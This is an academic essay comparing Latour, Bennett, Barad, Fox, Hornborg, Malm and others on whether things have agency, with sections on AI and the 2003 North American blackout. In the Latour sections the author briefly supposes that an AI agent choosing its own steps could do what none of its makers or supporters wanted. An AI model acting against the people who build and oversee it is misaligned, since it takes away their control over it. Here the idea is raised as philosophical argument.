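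The drivers' goal has changed, as in the story of the gun, but the engineers have also changed the material in which they express their wishes, from words to concrete. Latour calls this delegation. The bump does part of a policeman's job, night and day, while the engineers are somewhere else. Something that a person did long ago, and has perhaps forgotten, still affects today's drivers.

A concrete speed bump also works differently from a policeman. A policeman can wave an ambulance through, but the bump jolts the patient inside, and drivers can't argue with it. Latour writes that such detours lend a policeman "the permanence and obstinacy of stone". He therefore rejects words such as "objectified" or "materialised" for what the engineers have done, because they suggest an all-powerful person imposing a plan on shapeless matter and leave out what the matter contributes.

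Latour's idea that a past action can still be at work in a present object sounds much like Marx's dead labour. Latour sees the resemblance and invites readers to think of technology as "congealed labor". But he also attacks critics who accuse people of fetishism and want them to see only human work behind the machine. He compares these critics to the NRA, since both say that things do nothing and people do everything. He calls their account a fine story that comes centuries too late, because people have already handed over to things so much of what they do that no purely human society is left to uncover.

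The comparison with the NRA is unfair to Marx, who never thought machinery was neutral and held that most of it forces people to work in common. He and Latour disagree more narrowly, over what to ask about a machine. Marx asks whose labour is in it and who profits from it, and the fact that a speed bump jolts ambulances has little bearing on that. Latour asks how the engineers' wish changed as it was built into concrete, and he says much less about who paid for the bump.

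### What Latour does not claim

Latour does not claim that objects have minds, though readers often suppose that he does. He invites this reading by writing that both human and nonhuman agents can have goals, but he adds at once that engineers prefer to call the goals of things functions. Later in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* he says that he does not aim to extend subjectivity to things or to treat humans like objects, and he allows that purposeful action may not be a property of objects. The editors who reprinted Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, an essay on everyday artefacts, likewise say in their introduction that actor-network theorists do not claim that machines think or decide as people do, only that they often play a comparable part.

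Latour also does not think that people and things are alike. Tommaso Venturini, a sociologist who worked with him, points out in an article on Latour and AI that a speed bump is cheaper than a police officer and never needs a rest (Venturini, 2023). If it worked exactly as an officer does, nobody would have a reason to build one.

Latour grants that objects may lack intentions but adds, surprisingly, that intentions "are not properties of humans either". He assigns them to institutions. A gun forgotten in the ground is a piece of metal, and a gunner without a gun is still human but no longer a soldier. The intentions a gunner can have as a soldier, such as holding a position or covering a retreat, depend on an army and its equipment.

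*On Recalling ANT* (Latour, 1998) comes from a conference talk in which Latour complained about the words "actor", "network" and "theory", and about the hyphen in "actor-network theory". He describes subjectivity as a "circulating capacity" that people partly gain or lose as they connect to particular practices. On this view, an actor acquires its intentions and morality in the network rather than bringing them to it ready-made.

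This claim is much stronger than the claim that hammers make a difference, and the examples support only part of it. They show that people could not form most of their intentions without institutions and equipment. It does not follow that the intentions belong to the institutions. Nobody can swim without water, but the ability to swim belongs to the swimmer.

Latour also denies that either people or technology is in charge. The philosopher Martin Heidegger had argued that people are deluded if they think they can master technology, because it has made them into its instruments. Latour calls this view and the NRA's symmetrical myths. In each, one party sets the goal (the human being for the NRA, technology for Heidegger) and the other carries it out, adding nothing. If goals usually change when people and things join up, neither party gets exactly the goal it started with, and neither is the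 other's master.

### What Latour said about computers

Latour wrote little about artificial intelligence. Venturini searched his works and found only one paper on it, but there is at least one more. In *The Powers of Fac Similes*, Latour (2008) reads Alan Turing's famous article on machine intelligence alongside the novels of Richard Powers.

Venturini is referring to Latour's conversation with Powers, *A dialog with Richard Powers in Honor of HAL* (Latour and Powers, 1997). HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The paper begins by asking readers to imagine two people who have never met, a novelist in the American Midwest and another writer in Paris, who send each other electronic messages for several months. The arrangement mimics the test Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

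The test disturbs Powers. If a mindless machine can pass it by imitation, he asks, how does he know that his own consciousness isn't a kind of cheating, a flattering interpretation of whatever his brain's lower-level machinery produces? Latour isn't disturbed. In a passage that Venturini quotes, he imagines a Turing test for shovelling that compares a labourer with a shovel to an earth-moving machine. Anybody can tell them apart, because the machine moves tons where the labourer moves kilos, and that is why people built it. He thinks the same holds for intelligence, and even for emotion, where Hollywood is the powerful machine. People want machines to be unequal to them, so he finds it bizarre to test whether the two are equal. He also sees no reason to infer from the inequality that machines are escaping or dominating their makers.

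The comparison is a good argument against the idea that the point of building a computer is to imitate a person, but it is less reassuring about control. The driver of an earth-mover decides where to dig, however powerful the engine is. But an AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so making it more capable can also mean that it decides more for itself.

Latour also objects to how Turing set up the test, which matches what Latour calls a "naked, isolated intelligent human" against an equally naked machine. He says people and things are too entangled for anyone to separate them before the test begins, especially where intelligence is concerned, which he calls the most heavily equipped of all human faculties. He had argued the same a little earlier in a review of Edwin Hutchins's 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*. There he wrote that thinking happens as representations pass from one medium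 to another among people who work in a group with many artefacts. In his view, laboratories think and instruments see, and individual minds do neither.

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Newspapers described the match as a contest between humanity and the machine. Latour told the French daily *Libération*, in remarks that Venturini also quotes, that this description was too hasty. He saw one form of *Homo sapiens* playing another. Kasparov, the world chess association and centuries of tradition faced the recorded games of the past and millions of hours of work by hundreds of IBM programmers.

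That sounds almost like Marx, since it treats the computer's play as the past labour of people. Pasquinelli could have said the part about the programmers, but he would be less likely to analyse Kasparov in the same way as the computer, as Latour does. Latour is less symmetrical than usual here in how he treats people and things. He describes Deep Blue entirely by the people whose work went into it and leaves out its processors, which searched through far more positions than any programmer could. By his own definition the processors were actors, since the program would have lost without them.

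Three months later he returned to the theme in an interview, published as *There is no information, only transformation* (Lovink and Schultz, 1997). He objected to the picture of the computer as "a foreign body, a meteorite" that has crashed into human life. People have been fitting calculating machines into society since Blaise Pascal built one in the seventeenth century, and the dream of a universal language that could encode everything goes back to Leibniz. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), again as Venturini quotes him, he hoped that computers would "cease to be objects defined simply by their inputs and outputs".

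If Latour is right, an intelligence without its network is like a pilot without an airport, who is still somebody but cannot fly. We would then be unable to ask how clever a machine is on its own, but we could still ask what it contributes, and Latour's definition of an actor shows how. An engineer can keep the tools, instructions and task the same and replace one AI model with another. If the second succeeds where the first failed, the model made the difference.

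Venturini, who extends these ideas to generative AI, concludes that machines will never break free of their creators, because nothing in the history of technology has broken free of anything. That is true if breaking free means needing no support. But a teenager whose parents pay for all his meals can still disobey them, and a machine that depends on power stations and programmers could likewise do what none of the people supporting it wanted. The machine's makers have some reason to expect this, because in Latour's account of goal translation, a person who takes up a tool seldom ends with the aim he began with.

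## What do the new materialists add?

Crowley (2022) notes in *Accidental Agents* that, for Latour, agency emerges from alliances. Bennett (2010) goes further in *Vibrant Matter* and holds that matter is active in its own right, before it joins any alliance.

### Thing-power

One June morning in Baltimore, Bennett noticed a plastic work glove, a mat of oak pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick on the grate of a storm drain. The rat repelled her and the litter dismayed her, but the things also held her attention in a way she could not explain by what people had used them for. She calls this thing-power, the ability of inanimate things to act and have effects.

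She considers the obvious objection that the power lay in her and not in the rubbish, since she brought a lifetime of associations to it. She replies by asking whether the activity in her head might be an instance of the same vitality, since she is made of matter too. This reply is weak because being made of matter doesn't explain why some things can do what others can't, such as why a charged battery will light a lamp and a flat one won't.

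Her other examples depend less on who is looking. In the hills of garbage outside Manhattan, microbes turn waste into methane, and a black ooze of oil, cyanide and heavy metals trickles towards the groundwater. The rubbish keeps reacting and leaking after people have thrown it away. Bennett calls this vitality, by which she means that things have tendencies of their own as well as the capacity to obstruct human plans. She borrows the idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that every body strives to persist and that even a falling stone strives to keep moving. She denies that she is adding a soul or a life force to matter.

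Bennett also finds a precedent in English law. From about 1200 until 1846, if a knife or a carriage accidentally killed someone, the Crown could take it as a "deodand", a thing owed to God, and sell it to compensate for the harm. She thinks the law recognised that the object had a power of its own. But the owner bore the loss, so the law also worked as a fine on people who kept dangerous property.

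Bennett's reasons are partly political. She has what she calls a hunch that people consume and destroy more readily when they picture matter as dead. This is a psychological claim, and she gives no evidence that people who think of matter as lively waste less of it. Like Latour, she also objects that critics of fetishism see only the human power behind things, though she calls such criticism indispensable for holding officials to account.

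### The blackout of August 2003

Bennett comes to find the term "thing-power" misleading because it suggests that objects act alone. She argues that an actant never really acts alone, and that agency belongs to an assemblage, a temporary grouping of people and things whose joint effects belong to no single member. Her main example is the North American electricity grid, which failed on 14 August 2003 and left 50 million people without power.

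Her account relies on the difference between active and reactive power. In the grid, voltage and current rise and fall many times a second. When they rise and fall together, they deliver active power, which runs lamps and hairdryers. The motors in refrigerators and air conditioners also need reactive power, for which the two are out of step. Reactive power doesn't turn the motor, but it keeps up the voltage, the pressure that pushes current through the wires. It fades over distance, so power plants do best to produce it near where people use it.

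A 1992 law had allowed companies to buy electricity in one part of the United States and sell it to utilities far away. This trade put heavier loads on the transmission lines, which made them use up more reactive power. Producing more of it would have left the plants with less active power to sell, and the transmission companies could not compel them to produce it, so reactive power became scarce.

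On the day, according to Bennett, several generators in Ohio and Michigan dropped out for apparently unrelated reasons, and the current shifted to other lines. A brush fire burnt one line, and others touched trees. Each line that failed left more for the remaining lines to carry, until they overloaded too. Power plants have devices that disconnect them from the grid before abnormal conditions can damage them, and each disconnection protected one plant but added to the strain on the rest. Twenty generators along Lake Erie shut down within a minute. Power that had been flowing along the southern shore reversed and ran in a loop from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. More than a hundred plants stopped, including 22 nuclear reactors. Investigators could not explain why the cascade stopped.

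Drawing on the report of the official US–Canadian task force, Bennett names these actants:

- electricity, with its two kinds of power;
- the power plants, which had too few staff and overprotective safety devices;
- the transmission wires, which tolerate only so much heat;
- the brush fire in Ohio;
- FirstEnergy, an Ohio-based power company, and other energy traders, which had milked the grid without maintaining it;
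- consumers, whose demand kept growing with the government's encouragement;
- the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which had sought the 1992 law.

In a looser list she adds coal, sweat, computer programs, profit motives, economic theory and "fantasies of mastery".

The weakest part of Bennett's account is her claim that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". Current divides among the available lines according to how strongly each one impedes it, and engineers can calculate the result if they know which lines are working. The loop around Lake Erie surprised people because so many lines had dropped out so quickly, and it is not evidence that electrons choose their path.

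Bennett is more careful about responsibility. She says she would enjoy naming deregulation and corporate greed as the real culprits, but can honestly say only that companies are one of the places where reformers can intervene. She concludes that no one can bear full responsibility for effects that so many others helped to produce. She compares a person in an assemblage to a cyclist on a gravel road, who can throw her weight to one side but does not alone decide where the bicycle goes. She thinks moral outrage is sometimes indispensable, but that a politics that relies on it too much ends up justifying revenge.

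### The company's defence

FirstEnergy had its own reasons for spreading the responsibility, since one of its plants had dropped out early in the cascade. Its spokesman said that any analysis had to consider large unplanned flows of power from south to north. Bennett sums up the directors' position as "no one really is to blame" and concedes that hers comes close to it. Choat thinks this resemblance is damning. He notes that the Coca-Cola Company uses the same defense when it says obesity has too many causes for any one agent to be accountable.

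Choat wants theorists to work out which causes mattered most, not to find a scapegoat, and he thinks they can do so only by looking at the part each thing plays in production. For Choat, the most significant fact about the blackout is that a private company ran the grid for profit and so gave low priority to repairs and expert staff. When a tree falls on a power line, whoever owns it, the harm that follows depends largely on whether someone has paid for maintenance and for people who know what to do in a crisis. He therefore distinguishes between a mere power line and the same line as fixed capital.

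Bennett's own evidence supports him. The plants could have made more reactive power but held back because they would have lost sales. She also mentions lines touching trees without asking whose job it was to cut the trees back. Cubitt (2010), an early critic, went too far in calling it naive of her to leave out the deregulated energy market. She describes that market in some detail but gives it no special weight in her conclusion.

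Choat overstates his case as well. He writes as if FirstEnergy owned the whole grid, whereas Bennett describes many companies and a regulator. Publicly owned grids also fail. In March 1989 a solar storm brought down the grid of Hydro-Québec, which belongs to the provincial government, and cut off power to about six million people. But Choat's argument requires only that the pursuit of profit made the 2003 failure more likely or larger, and the shortage of reactive power is good evidence for that.

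Dale (2024), in *How Vital is Nature?*, makes a similar objection through parody, describing the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London as the joint work of boisterous oxygen molecules, a bend in the jet stream that kept the rain away, the unruly wiring of a fridge, and fire doors that "elected not to close". Dale unfairly says that Bennett exonerates companies and politicians, when in fact her list includes them. But the parody does show a weakness in using such a list as an explanation, because every item could be accurate and readers would still not learn why a block of flats had combustible cladding.

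### Key operators

The political theorists Bonnie Washick and Elizabeth Wingrove challenged Bennett on this in a 2015 exchange. Their essay, *Politics That Matter*, contrasts new materialism with an older Marxist criticism that depends on distinguishing people from things, since only people can be exploited. Choat, who draws on the essay, adds that theorists who stress change and contingency tend to overlook lasting forms of domination.

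In her reply, which Choat quotes, Bennett said she should have made her alternative to the politics of blame clearer. It includes trying to discern which parts of an assemblage are "currently key 'operators'" of its effects. Choat doubts that her theory can identify these operators, and leaves open whether the aim is present in *Vibrant Matter* at all. The book outlines this aim, since Bennett writes that power is not equally spread across an assemblage and defines an operator as whatever makes the decisive difference by being in the right place at the right time. She can therefore say without contradiction that some actants matter more than others.

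Her definition singles out triggers such as the brush fire and the trees, which were in the right place at the right time on 14 August. Without the fire, the grid would still have been short of reactive power on the next hot afternoon, when some other accident could have started a cascade. If someone had paid the plants to produce more reactive power, many different accidents would have done less harm. The lack of payment had lasted for years and would not have looked decisive at any one moment, but it matters more than the trigger to anyone who wants to prevent the next blackout.

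Bennett could adopt this test, because it doesn't require matter to be passive. She would then be ranking causes much as Choat does, with the profit motive near the top. Her reply therefore answers the charge that she treats all actants as equally important, but not the charge that she has no way to find the important ones.

Crowley defends her on other grounds, arguing that critics who say she has abolished politics mistake her advice to human beings for a general theory of political agency. She wants people to act more wisely among many other forces, and she openly puts human health and survival first. This is fair to her intentions, but people who follow the advice still have to decide where to intervene.

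### Intra-action and the agential cut

Karen Barad rejects the picture suggested by Bennett's assemblages, whose members, such as wires and power plants, seem to exist before they come together. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad contrasts interaction with "intra-action". Two billiard balls interact, since each has its own weight and position before they collide. In an intra-action, things become distinct from one another only through their relation. Barad takes this to hold for the world in general, so agents do not exist before they relate to one another. Agency is then the continuing process in which such distinctions form and change, rather than something that a person or a thing has.

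Barad draws on a famous experiment in which a physicist fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron that reaches the screen behind the barrier leaves a single dot. After many thousands of electrons, the dots form a series of bands, with many dots in some places and almost none in others. Waves that pass through two slits make bands like these because they reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others. If the physicist adds a device that registers which slit each electron goes through, the bands disappear and the dots pile up much as small pellets would.

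Barad follows the physicist Niels Bohr in holding that there is no fact about which slit an electron went through unless the equipment includes something that can register it. Bohr came to reject the explanation that the electron always had a definite path and the device disturbed it. On this view, a statement that the electron went through the left slit describes the electron together with the equipment used. Barad calls the two together a "phenomenon" and counts the measuring apparatus as part of what the physicist measures.

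A physicist must still be able to say that one thing measured another. Barad calls the boundary between the instrument and the object an agential cut, and where it falls depends on how the equipment is set up. Barad borrows an illustration from Bohr, in which someone feels her way through a dark room with a stick. If she grips the stick firmly, it works as an extension of her arm and she feels the wall. If she holds it loosely, she feels the stick itself. The stick is part of the instrument in the first case and the object in the second, and examining the stick would not reveal which.

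Physicists agree about the bands but disagree about how to interpret them. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, every electron has a definite path. The experiment is therefore consistent with Barad's view but does not establish it. Extending that view from electrons to social life is even harder to justify. Drawing on the political scientist Leela Fernandes's study of a jute mill in Calcutta, Barad argues that the machines, the shop floor and the workers' divisions of class and gender help to produce one another. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from Fernandes's fieldwork, not from quantum physics.

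Barad also holds that people are accountable for the cuts they take part in, including what those cuts exclude. Rekret (2016), in *A critique of new materialism*, objects that Barad, Bennett and Braidotti all make ethics continuous with a theory of what exists, and that this does little to help us understand how relations between people and nature are changing. A researcher can know that every measurement leaves something out without knowing which omissions are unjust.

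One can apply the idea modestly to AI. A tester scores a model using particular instructions, software tools and time limits. What the score describes depends on whether she counts the tools as part of the system being tested or as part of the test. She can accept this and still believe that the model had its weights before anyone tested it.

### Where they part company

DeLanda would resist Barad's idea that things depend on their relations to exist. In his theory of assemblages, parts keep their identity and can leave one assemblage for another, as when a mechanic moves an engine from one car to another. But a part's capacities depend on what it interacts with. A knife in a drawer is still sharp, but it can cut only if there is something to cut.

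Bennett quotes DeLanda's claim that inorganic matter organises itself. His examples include crystals, and waves that keep their shape as they travel through the ocean or a laser. From such cases he infers that matter has an "inherent creativity". That term is too strong, because the examples show that order can arise without a designer, not that anything is trying to produce it.

Suppose an overhead power line heats up, sags and touches a tree. Latour would ask what difference the line made to what happened next, and he would need no theory of metal to answer. Bennett would add that metal has its own tendency to expand, which no engineer gave it. DeLanda would trace that tendency to the metal's structure, which the line would keep if engineers took it down and used it elsewhere. Barad would deny that the line has a determinate nature apart from the arrangements it is part of.

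They also differ about capitalism. According to Choat, DeLanda thinks that people who speak of "capitalism" treat a generality as if it were a thing, and Latour once wrote that capitalism does not exist. Bennett is more willing to discuss deregulation and greed, and Barad to discuss class. The sociologist Nick Fox puts capitalism at the centre of a new materialist study of AI.

### Fox on AI and capitalism

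Fox (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Black Hole of Capitalism*, takes his method from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who also gave Bennett the term "assemblage". They use "affect" to mean a power to affect other things or be affected by them, whether or not it involves feeling. A capacity is what something can do in a particular assemblage. ChatGPT, for example, can get a pupil a good mark for an essay or spare a company the cost of customer-service staff. Fox argues that nobody knows what an AI system can do until they know which people and things it works with.

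He sets out to ask which people and things each application brings together, how they affect one another, what capacities result and how power flows among them. He then takes one case from each of four industries:

- *Medicine.* The company Optellum trained a system on images of 14,761 benign and 932 malignant lung lesions. It tells dangerous lesions from harmless ones more accurately than the risk models that radiologists commonly use.
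- *Commerce.* Netflix's recommendation system helps the company keep its subscribers and gather data about them.
- *Finance.* Software at the bank JPMorgan Chase matches names in news reports and company documents to the right firms in its databases, which helps the bank judge risks.
- *Manufacturing.* Researchers trained a neural network to pick the best 3D-printing process for a part, and it chose appropriately for 97 per cent of new designs.

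Fox finds that all four systems save labour or other costs and give the businesses that use them an advantage over competitors. He explains this by "supply-and-demand affects". For example, stainless steel resists rust, so makers of cutlery and surgical instruments want it, and producers compete to supply them. As a result, every firm must keep cutting costs, and more and more human activity becomes part of the market. The "black hole" in his title refers to this result, which nobody intends. He expects AI to make work less secure and inequality worse. He recommends public ownership, cooperatives, price controls and windfall taxes, which AI could help governments to plan.

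A Marxist could agree with most of that, but Fox reaches it without a Marxist ontology. He rejects the idea of an economic base underneath politics and culture, and he does not treat capitalism as a step on the way to communism. He follows the effects of goods and money as well as those of human labour. His study shows that a new materialist can criticise capitalism, even if DeLanda objects to the word.

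It is less clear how much the concepts of affect and capacity add to Fox's analysis. They help him avoid calling AI good or bad in itself and explain why a cooperative might put the same software to better use, but Marx had already said this about machinery. Fox also doesn't answer his questions one by one for each case. He mostly lists what the system can do and how much money it saves, and a reader could replace "capacity" with "use" and lose very little. The cases don't support the larger forecasts either, because he chose four commercial or industrial applications and measured no changes in jobs or wages.

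Fox adds the claim that supply and demand are "more-than-human" forces because they operate beyond anyone's intentions. Marxists would object that rust resistance belongs to the steel, while the pressure to undercut a rival comes from property and competition among people. Describing that pressure as an effect of goods and money is close to what Marx meant by fetishism. Fox also denies that there is another level behind everyday life, yet he explains both a hospital tool and a film recommendation by the same worldwide dynamic.

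Fox criticizes earlier studies of AI and capitalism for neglecting what AI itself can do. But he reports nothing that any of the four systems did against the wishes of the people who built or bought it. A scan reader that works as its makers hoped fits Marx's description of an instrument at least as well as it fits Bennett's description of a thing with tendencies of its own.

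## Is having effects enough to count as acting?

Nobody in this dispute denies that things have effects, but the Swedish anthropologist Alf Hornborg, who draws on Marx, argues in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017) that having effects does not amount to acting. Other critics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Some think that Latour and Bennett don't hold companies responsible enough, or that their theories make lasting inequalities hard to see. Others doubt that sociologists can report what things do at all.

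### The stone and the dog

In *Objects don't have desires* (2021), Hornborg takes agency to be the capacity to choose a response. He illustrates this with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's comparison between kicking a stone and kicking a dog. The kicker can work out roughly where the stone will land but not what the dog will do, because it may run, cower or bite. Bateson himself used the comparison to show that the kick supplies the energy that moves the stone, while the dog moves using its own. Elsewhere, Hornborg credits all living things with some capacity of this kind to choose a response.

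So Hornborg draws his line between subjects and objects, not between humans and everything else. He thinks Latour conflates three distinctions: subject and object, society and nature, and human and nonhuman. A mouse belongs to nature but is a subject because it feels, while a speed bump belongs to society and is an object. The word "nonhuman" puts both in one class, though Hornborg thinks the difference between them matters far more than what they share.

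If acting only means having consequences, an earthquake acts in the same sense as a parliament passing a law. Hornborg thinks this makes sense only if social life is as mechanical as a rockfall or if everything has desires. As evidence that Latour leans towards the second view, he cites a phrase about technology's "desire to be born" from the cover of *Aramis*, Latour's 1996 book about a failed automated transport system for Paris. But Latour wrote *Aramis* partly as a novel, in which the train makes speeches, and elsewhere he denies that things have minds. Hornborg also leaves out a third possibility, that people do have purposes but Latour doesn't use the word "actor" to distinguish them from things.

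Torill Christine Lindstrøm, a psychologist at the University of Bergen, objects to using the word that way. *Agency 'in itself'* (Lindstrøm, 2015) responds to archaeologists who had adopted Latour's symmetry. One of them had called the Roman road beneath Oxford Street in London an actant because it still directs the steps of thousands of people a day. Lindstrøm replies that archaeologists have always known that the past shapes the present, and argues that a term that applies equally to "pebbles, peanuts, ponies and people" is meaningless and explains nothing.

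She would keep "actant" for whatever acts and call everything else that has effects an "effectant". A rock that falls on a house is an effectant, and so is a person who falls on it. A tree whose roots dig into the wall is a harder case, because it reacts to chemical and physical stimuli but has no choice. An insect that eats the wall does act, because its nervous system lets it learn and vary its behaviour. She applies the same reasoning to Latour's gunman, who could have chosen another weapon, while his gun could not choose who used it.

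Her claim about meaning is too strong. Every material body has mass, yet "mass" is a useful word because some bodies have more of it than others. Latour's term also doesn't cover everything in a given case, since a hammer that stays in its drawer plays no part in the carpentry. The archaeologist Artur Ribeiro, who took Lindstrøm's side, gives a better version of the objection. In *Against object agency*, Ribeiro (2016) complains that agency as his opponent defines it is almost impossible to distinguish from "cause". A researcher who says that the Roman road acts would then mean only that it is one of the causes of where people walk.

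Latour answered this in his 2005 introduction to actor-network theory. He wrote that things can determine what happens or do nothing, but they can also allow, encourage, suggest, block or forbid. A wall stops a ball, but a driver can ignore a speed bump at the risk of damaging the suspension, so "cause" is sometimes too crude a word. But "discourage" already describes what the bump does to drivers, and calling the bump an actor adds little. The term is probably most useful as a reminder, since a researcher who has to list the actors is less likely to overlook the bump.

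Ribeiro's opponent was Tim Flohr Sørensen, who had argued in *Hammers and nails* (2016) that Lindstrøm misrepresented the idea of object agency and caricatured the archaeologists who use it. Lindstrøm replied in 2017, again insisting on separating agency from effects and the living from the non-living, and Sørensen responded in 2018. They hardly disagreed about what roads do, so more evidence about roads would not have settled the dispute.

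Another anthropologist, Andrew Kipnis, takes a middle position in a 2015 essay on Latour and his opponents, granting that nonhumans have agency but distinguishing between kinds of it. Alfred Gell drew a similar distinction in the 1990s between people, as primary agents, and artefacts, as secondary agents that carry people's intentions into the world. This approach accepts Latour's use of the word "agency" while keeping the distinction his critics want. It seems the most sensible way to settle a quarrel about vocabulary, but the harder work of saying what the kinds are remains. Gell's two kinds don't fit AI agents, because an agent that chooses its own steps towards someone else's goal isn't simply carrying out a person's intention, and it may have no intentions of its own.

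### Shells, ploughs and cotton mills

Hornborg's second argument is about where a machine's power comes from. Marx applied his idea of fetishism to money and commodities. In *Symbolic technologies* (2001), Hornborg extends it to machines.

Hornborg explains the idea with an example from the Andes. Before the Spanish conquest, Andean lords imported the shells of *Spondylus*, a thorny oyster, from the coast of Ecuador. People associated the shells with water and fertility and offered them to the gods to secure good harvests. A lord who had shells could therefore claim credit for the harvest and, with it, the peasants' labour. *The political economy of technofetishism* (2015) compares the shells with the foot-plough and the loom of the same period. The work a peasant could do with a plough in a day depended on strength and skill, while the work a lord could get out of a shell was limited only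 by how much people were prepared to believe. The shell would have lost its power if they had stopped believing, but the plough would still have turned the soil.

Hornborg thinks a steam engine has more in common with the shell than with the plough, where most people would class it, because a cotton mill could run only as long as the world market supplied it with raw cotton at the right price. *Submitting to Objects*, in which he develops the argument, has figures for 1850. A British mill owner who sold £1,000 worth of cotton cloth was selling the product of 4,092 hours of British labour. For the same money he could buy a year's yield of raw cotton from 58.6 hectares overseas, which had taken 32,619 hours of mostly slave labour to produce. He was getting about eight hours of overseas labour for each hour of British labour. The mill therefore saved time and land in Britain while using up both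 elsewhere. Hornborg concludes that people who attribute the cloth to the machine's ingenuity overlook the exchange that kept it running.

This also corrects Marx, who thought that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital. According to *Technology as Fetish*, Marxists and mainstream economists both believe that machines owe their power to their own properties, which human ingenuity gave them. Hornborg asks how capital can become exempt from political criticism as soon as it takes the form of technology. By his reasoning, workers who took over a mill in 1850 and ran it as a cooperative would still have depended on slaves for their cotton.

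Hornborg thinks Latour can help Marxists see this. In his 2015 article he calls Latour's interest in the agency of artefacts "supremely valid", and he draws on an observation by Latour and the primatologist Shirley Strum that baboons have only their bodies to hold their relations together, whereas people can anchor theirs in words, symbols and lasting objects. Machines are therefore part of how some people hold power over others. But Hornborg complains that Latour takes no interest in global inequality, and that without a distinction between subjects and objects nobody can explain how the shell differs from the plough. In 2015 he still spoke of the agency of artefacts, but he rejected that idea in the title of his 2017 article.

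The mill is only partly comparable to the shell. A shell loses its power when people lose faith in it. A mill stands idle when cotton becomes too expensive, as a plough does when nobody can feed the ploughman, but its engine can still do everything it could do before. Hornborg's figures are good evidence that unequal exchange paid for the mills, but they don't cover what a machine does once it is running. A similar study of the mines, chip factories and data labellers behind an AI model would be worth having, though it would have the same limit.

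### Who can resist?

Andreas Malm, a Marxist historian of fossil fuels, has the most openly political reasons for rejecting the agency of things. In *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), he judges any theory by whether it helps people stop burning coal and oil. As Stamenkovic explains in a sympathetic review, *Against 'hybridism'* (2020), Malm holds that everything that acts has effects, but that only beings with intentions act. On this argument, Latour's followers can either ascribe intentions to rivers and clouds, which makes the word "intention" meaningless, or say that an agent needs no intentions, which separates agency from having a mind.

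Malm thinks the second choice is dangerous because climate change is an unintended result of burning coal. If theorists credit the unintended effects of human action to the materials involved, they attribute warming to coal and carbon dioxide and leave out the people who dug up the coal and sold it. Malm replies that coal doesn't burn itself, and that people who act through the carbon cycle have more agency as a result. He grants that nature goes its own way regardless of human plans, but argues that it cannot set itself free and that only human agency makes resistance conceivable.

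Malm therefore wants to separate the part of any problem that people made from the part they did not. One of his cases is the hole in the ozone layer, which Latour liked to use as an example of how mixed up nature and society are. Malm finds the two easy to separate here. The chlorine in chlorofluorocarbons destroys ozone through a natural reaction that governments could not ban. The social part is that companies manufactured these chemicals, and governments could ban them from doing so.

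Even if Malm is right about the political consequences of saying that things have agency, that does not show that they lack it, since a belief can be both harmful and true. He also seems to assume that the amount of responsibility is fixed, so that any share given to coal must be taken from the coal companies. But a man who hires an arsonist is no less guilty because the arsonist also acts. Malm's argument is stronger if he means only that companies will use such theories as an excuse, as the power company did with similar reasoning after the 2003 blackout.

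Mads Ejsing argues in *Why the turn to matter matters* that post-Marxist critics have misdescribed the new materialists. He says the new materialists want to re-examine criticism, responsibility and human politics, not give them up. This is true of Bennett, but it doesn't answer Choat's objection that her theory cannot pick out the causes that mattered most.

Latour preferred to attack the critics. In his 2004 essay "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?", he describes a two-step trick. When people revere some object, the critic tells them that it does nothing and that they have projected their own wishes onto it. When they conclude that they must be in charge themselves, he tells them that their class, genes or unconscious drives control what they do. The critic is right both times, and he never applies the first step to the things he himself believes in. Latour had begun to worry about this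 style of argument because climate change deniers were using it against climate scientists.

Some Marxist writing deserves this criticism. An author who says that a machine has no power of its own, but describes the market as though it had a will, has only moved the fetish from the machine to the market. But explaining why people hold a belief isn't always a trick. Hornborg supports his claim that admirers of the steam engine are deluded by counting hours of labour and hectares of land, and readers can check his figures. He observes that his opponents find the concept of fetishism condescending while Marxists find it liberating. It can be either, depending on whether the critic provides this kind of evidence.

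Malm also has Marxist opponents. In *Crossing a twister*, the sociologist Michael Kleinod accuses him of returning to the kind of materialism that Marx rejected in 1845, in which the world is something to look at rather than something people work on. Malm writes that a tree and a chainsaw are equally material but follow different laws, which is why the chainsaw can fell the tree. Kleinod replies that this explains neither how the chainsaw got into the forest nor what anyone is using it for. To explain that, Malm would need to discuss labour, property and class, which he does much less than one would expect of a historian of capitalism.

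Kleinod has doubts about the ozone example too. People choose materials for their properties, so anything they make already combines nature and labour, and he thinks separating the two adds nothing to what a chemist or an economist could say. He also objects that Malm equates nature with the environment, as if human beings were not part of nature. And Malm's focus on fossil fuels makes capitalism look like a problem only as long as it burns them, although a capitalism without them is at least imaginable. Kleinod is right about the chainsaw, but he is too hard on the ozone test, which helps campaigners identify what they can hope to change.

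Kleinod is not defending Latour. He partly agrees with Malm that actor-network theorists blur the question of who can act politically, and he mentions Callon's remark that the scallops became "dissidents". So a Marxist can reject Malm's sharp line between nature and society without believing that scallops act politically.

### What stays the same

Johan Söderberg and Adam Netzén, in *When all that is theory melts into (hot) air*, focus more on why some arrangements last than on whether things act. They compare actor-network theory with two schools of Marxism that put class struggle ahead of economic laws, and find that all three have trouble explaining stability. Some researchers close to Latour hold that people's interests form anew with each combination of people and machines. If so, nobody can say that a manager bought a machine to weaken the workers, because neither side had settled interests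 before the machine arrived. This view also makes it hard to explain why, after two centuries of changing machines, most people still work for wages for somebody who owns the equipment.

Latour would reply that things are what make arrangements last. Hotel managers attach heavy weights to room keys so that guests will hand them in, and the weights still have this effect when the manager is away. Söderberg and Netzén accept this, but say it reveals little about how things systematically support unequal power. The political theorist Langdon Winner had claimed that Robert Moses, who planned New York's roads, kept the bridges over the Long Island parkways low so that buses could not get through, which shut out people too poor to own a car. Söderberg and Netzén point out that researchers sympathetic to Latour responded by objecting that people could reinterpret the bridges or find a way round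 them.

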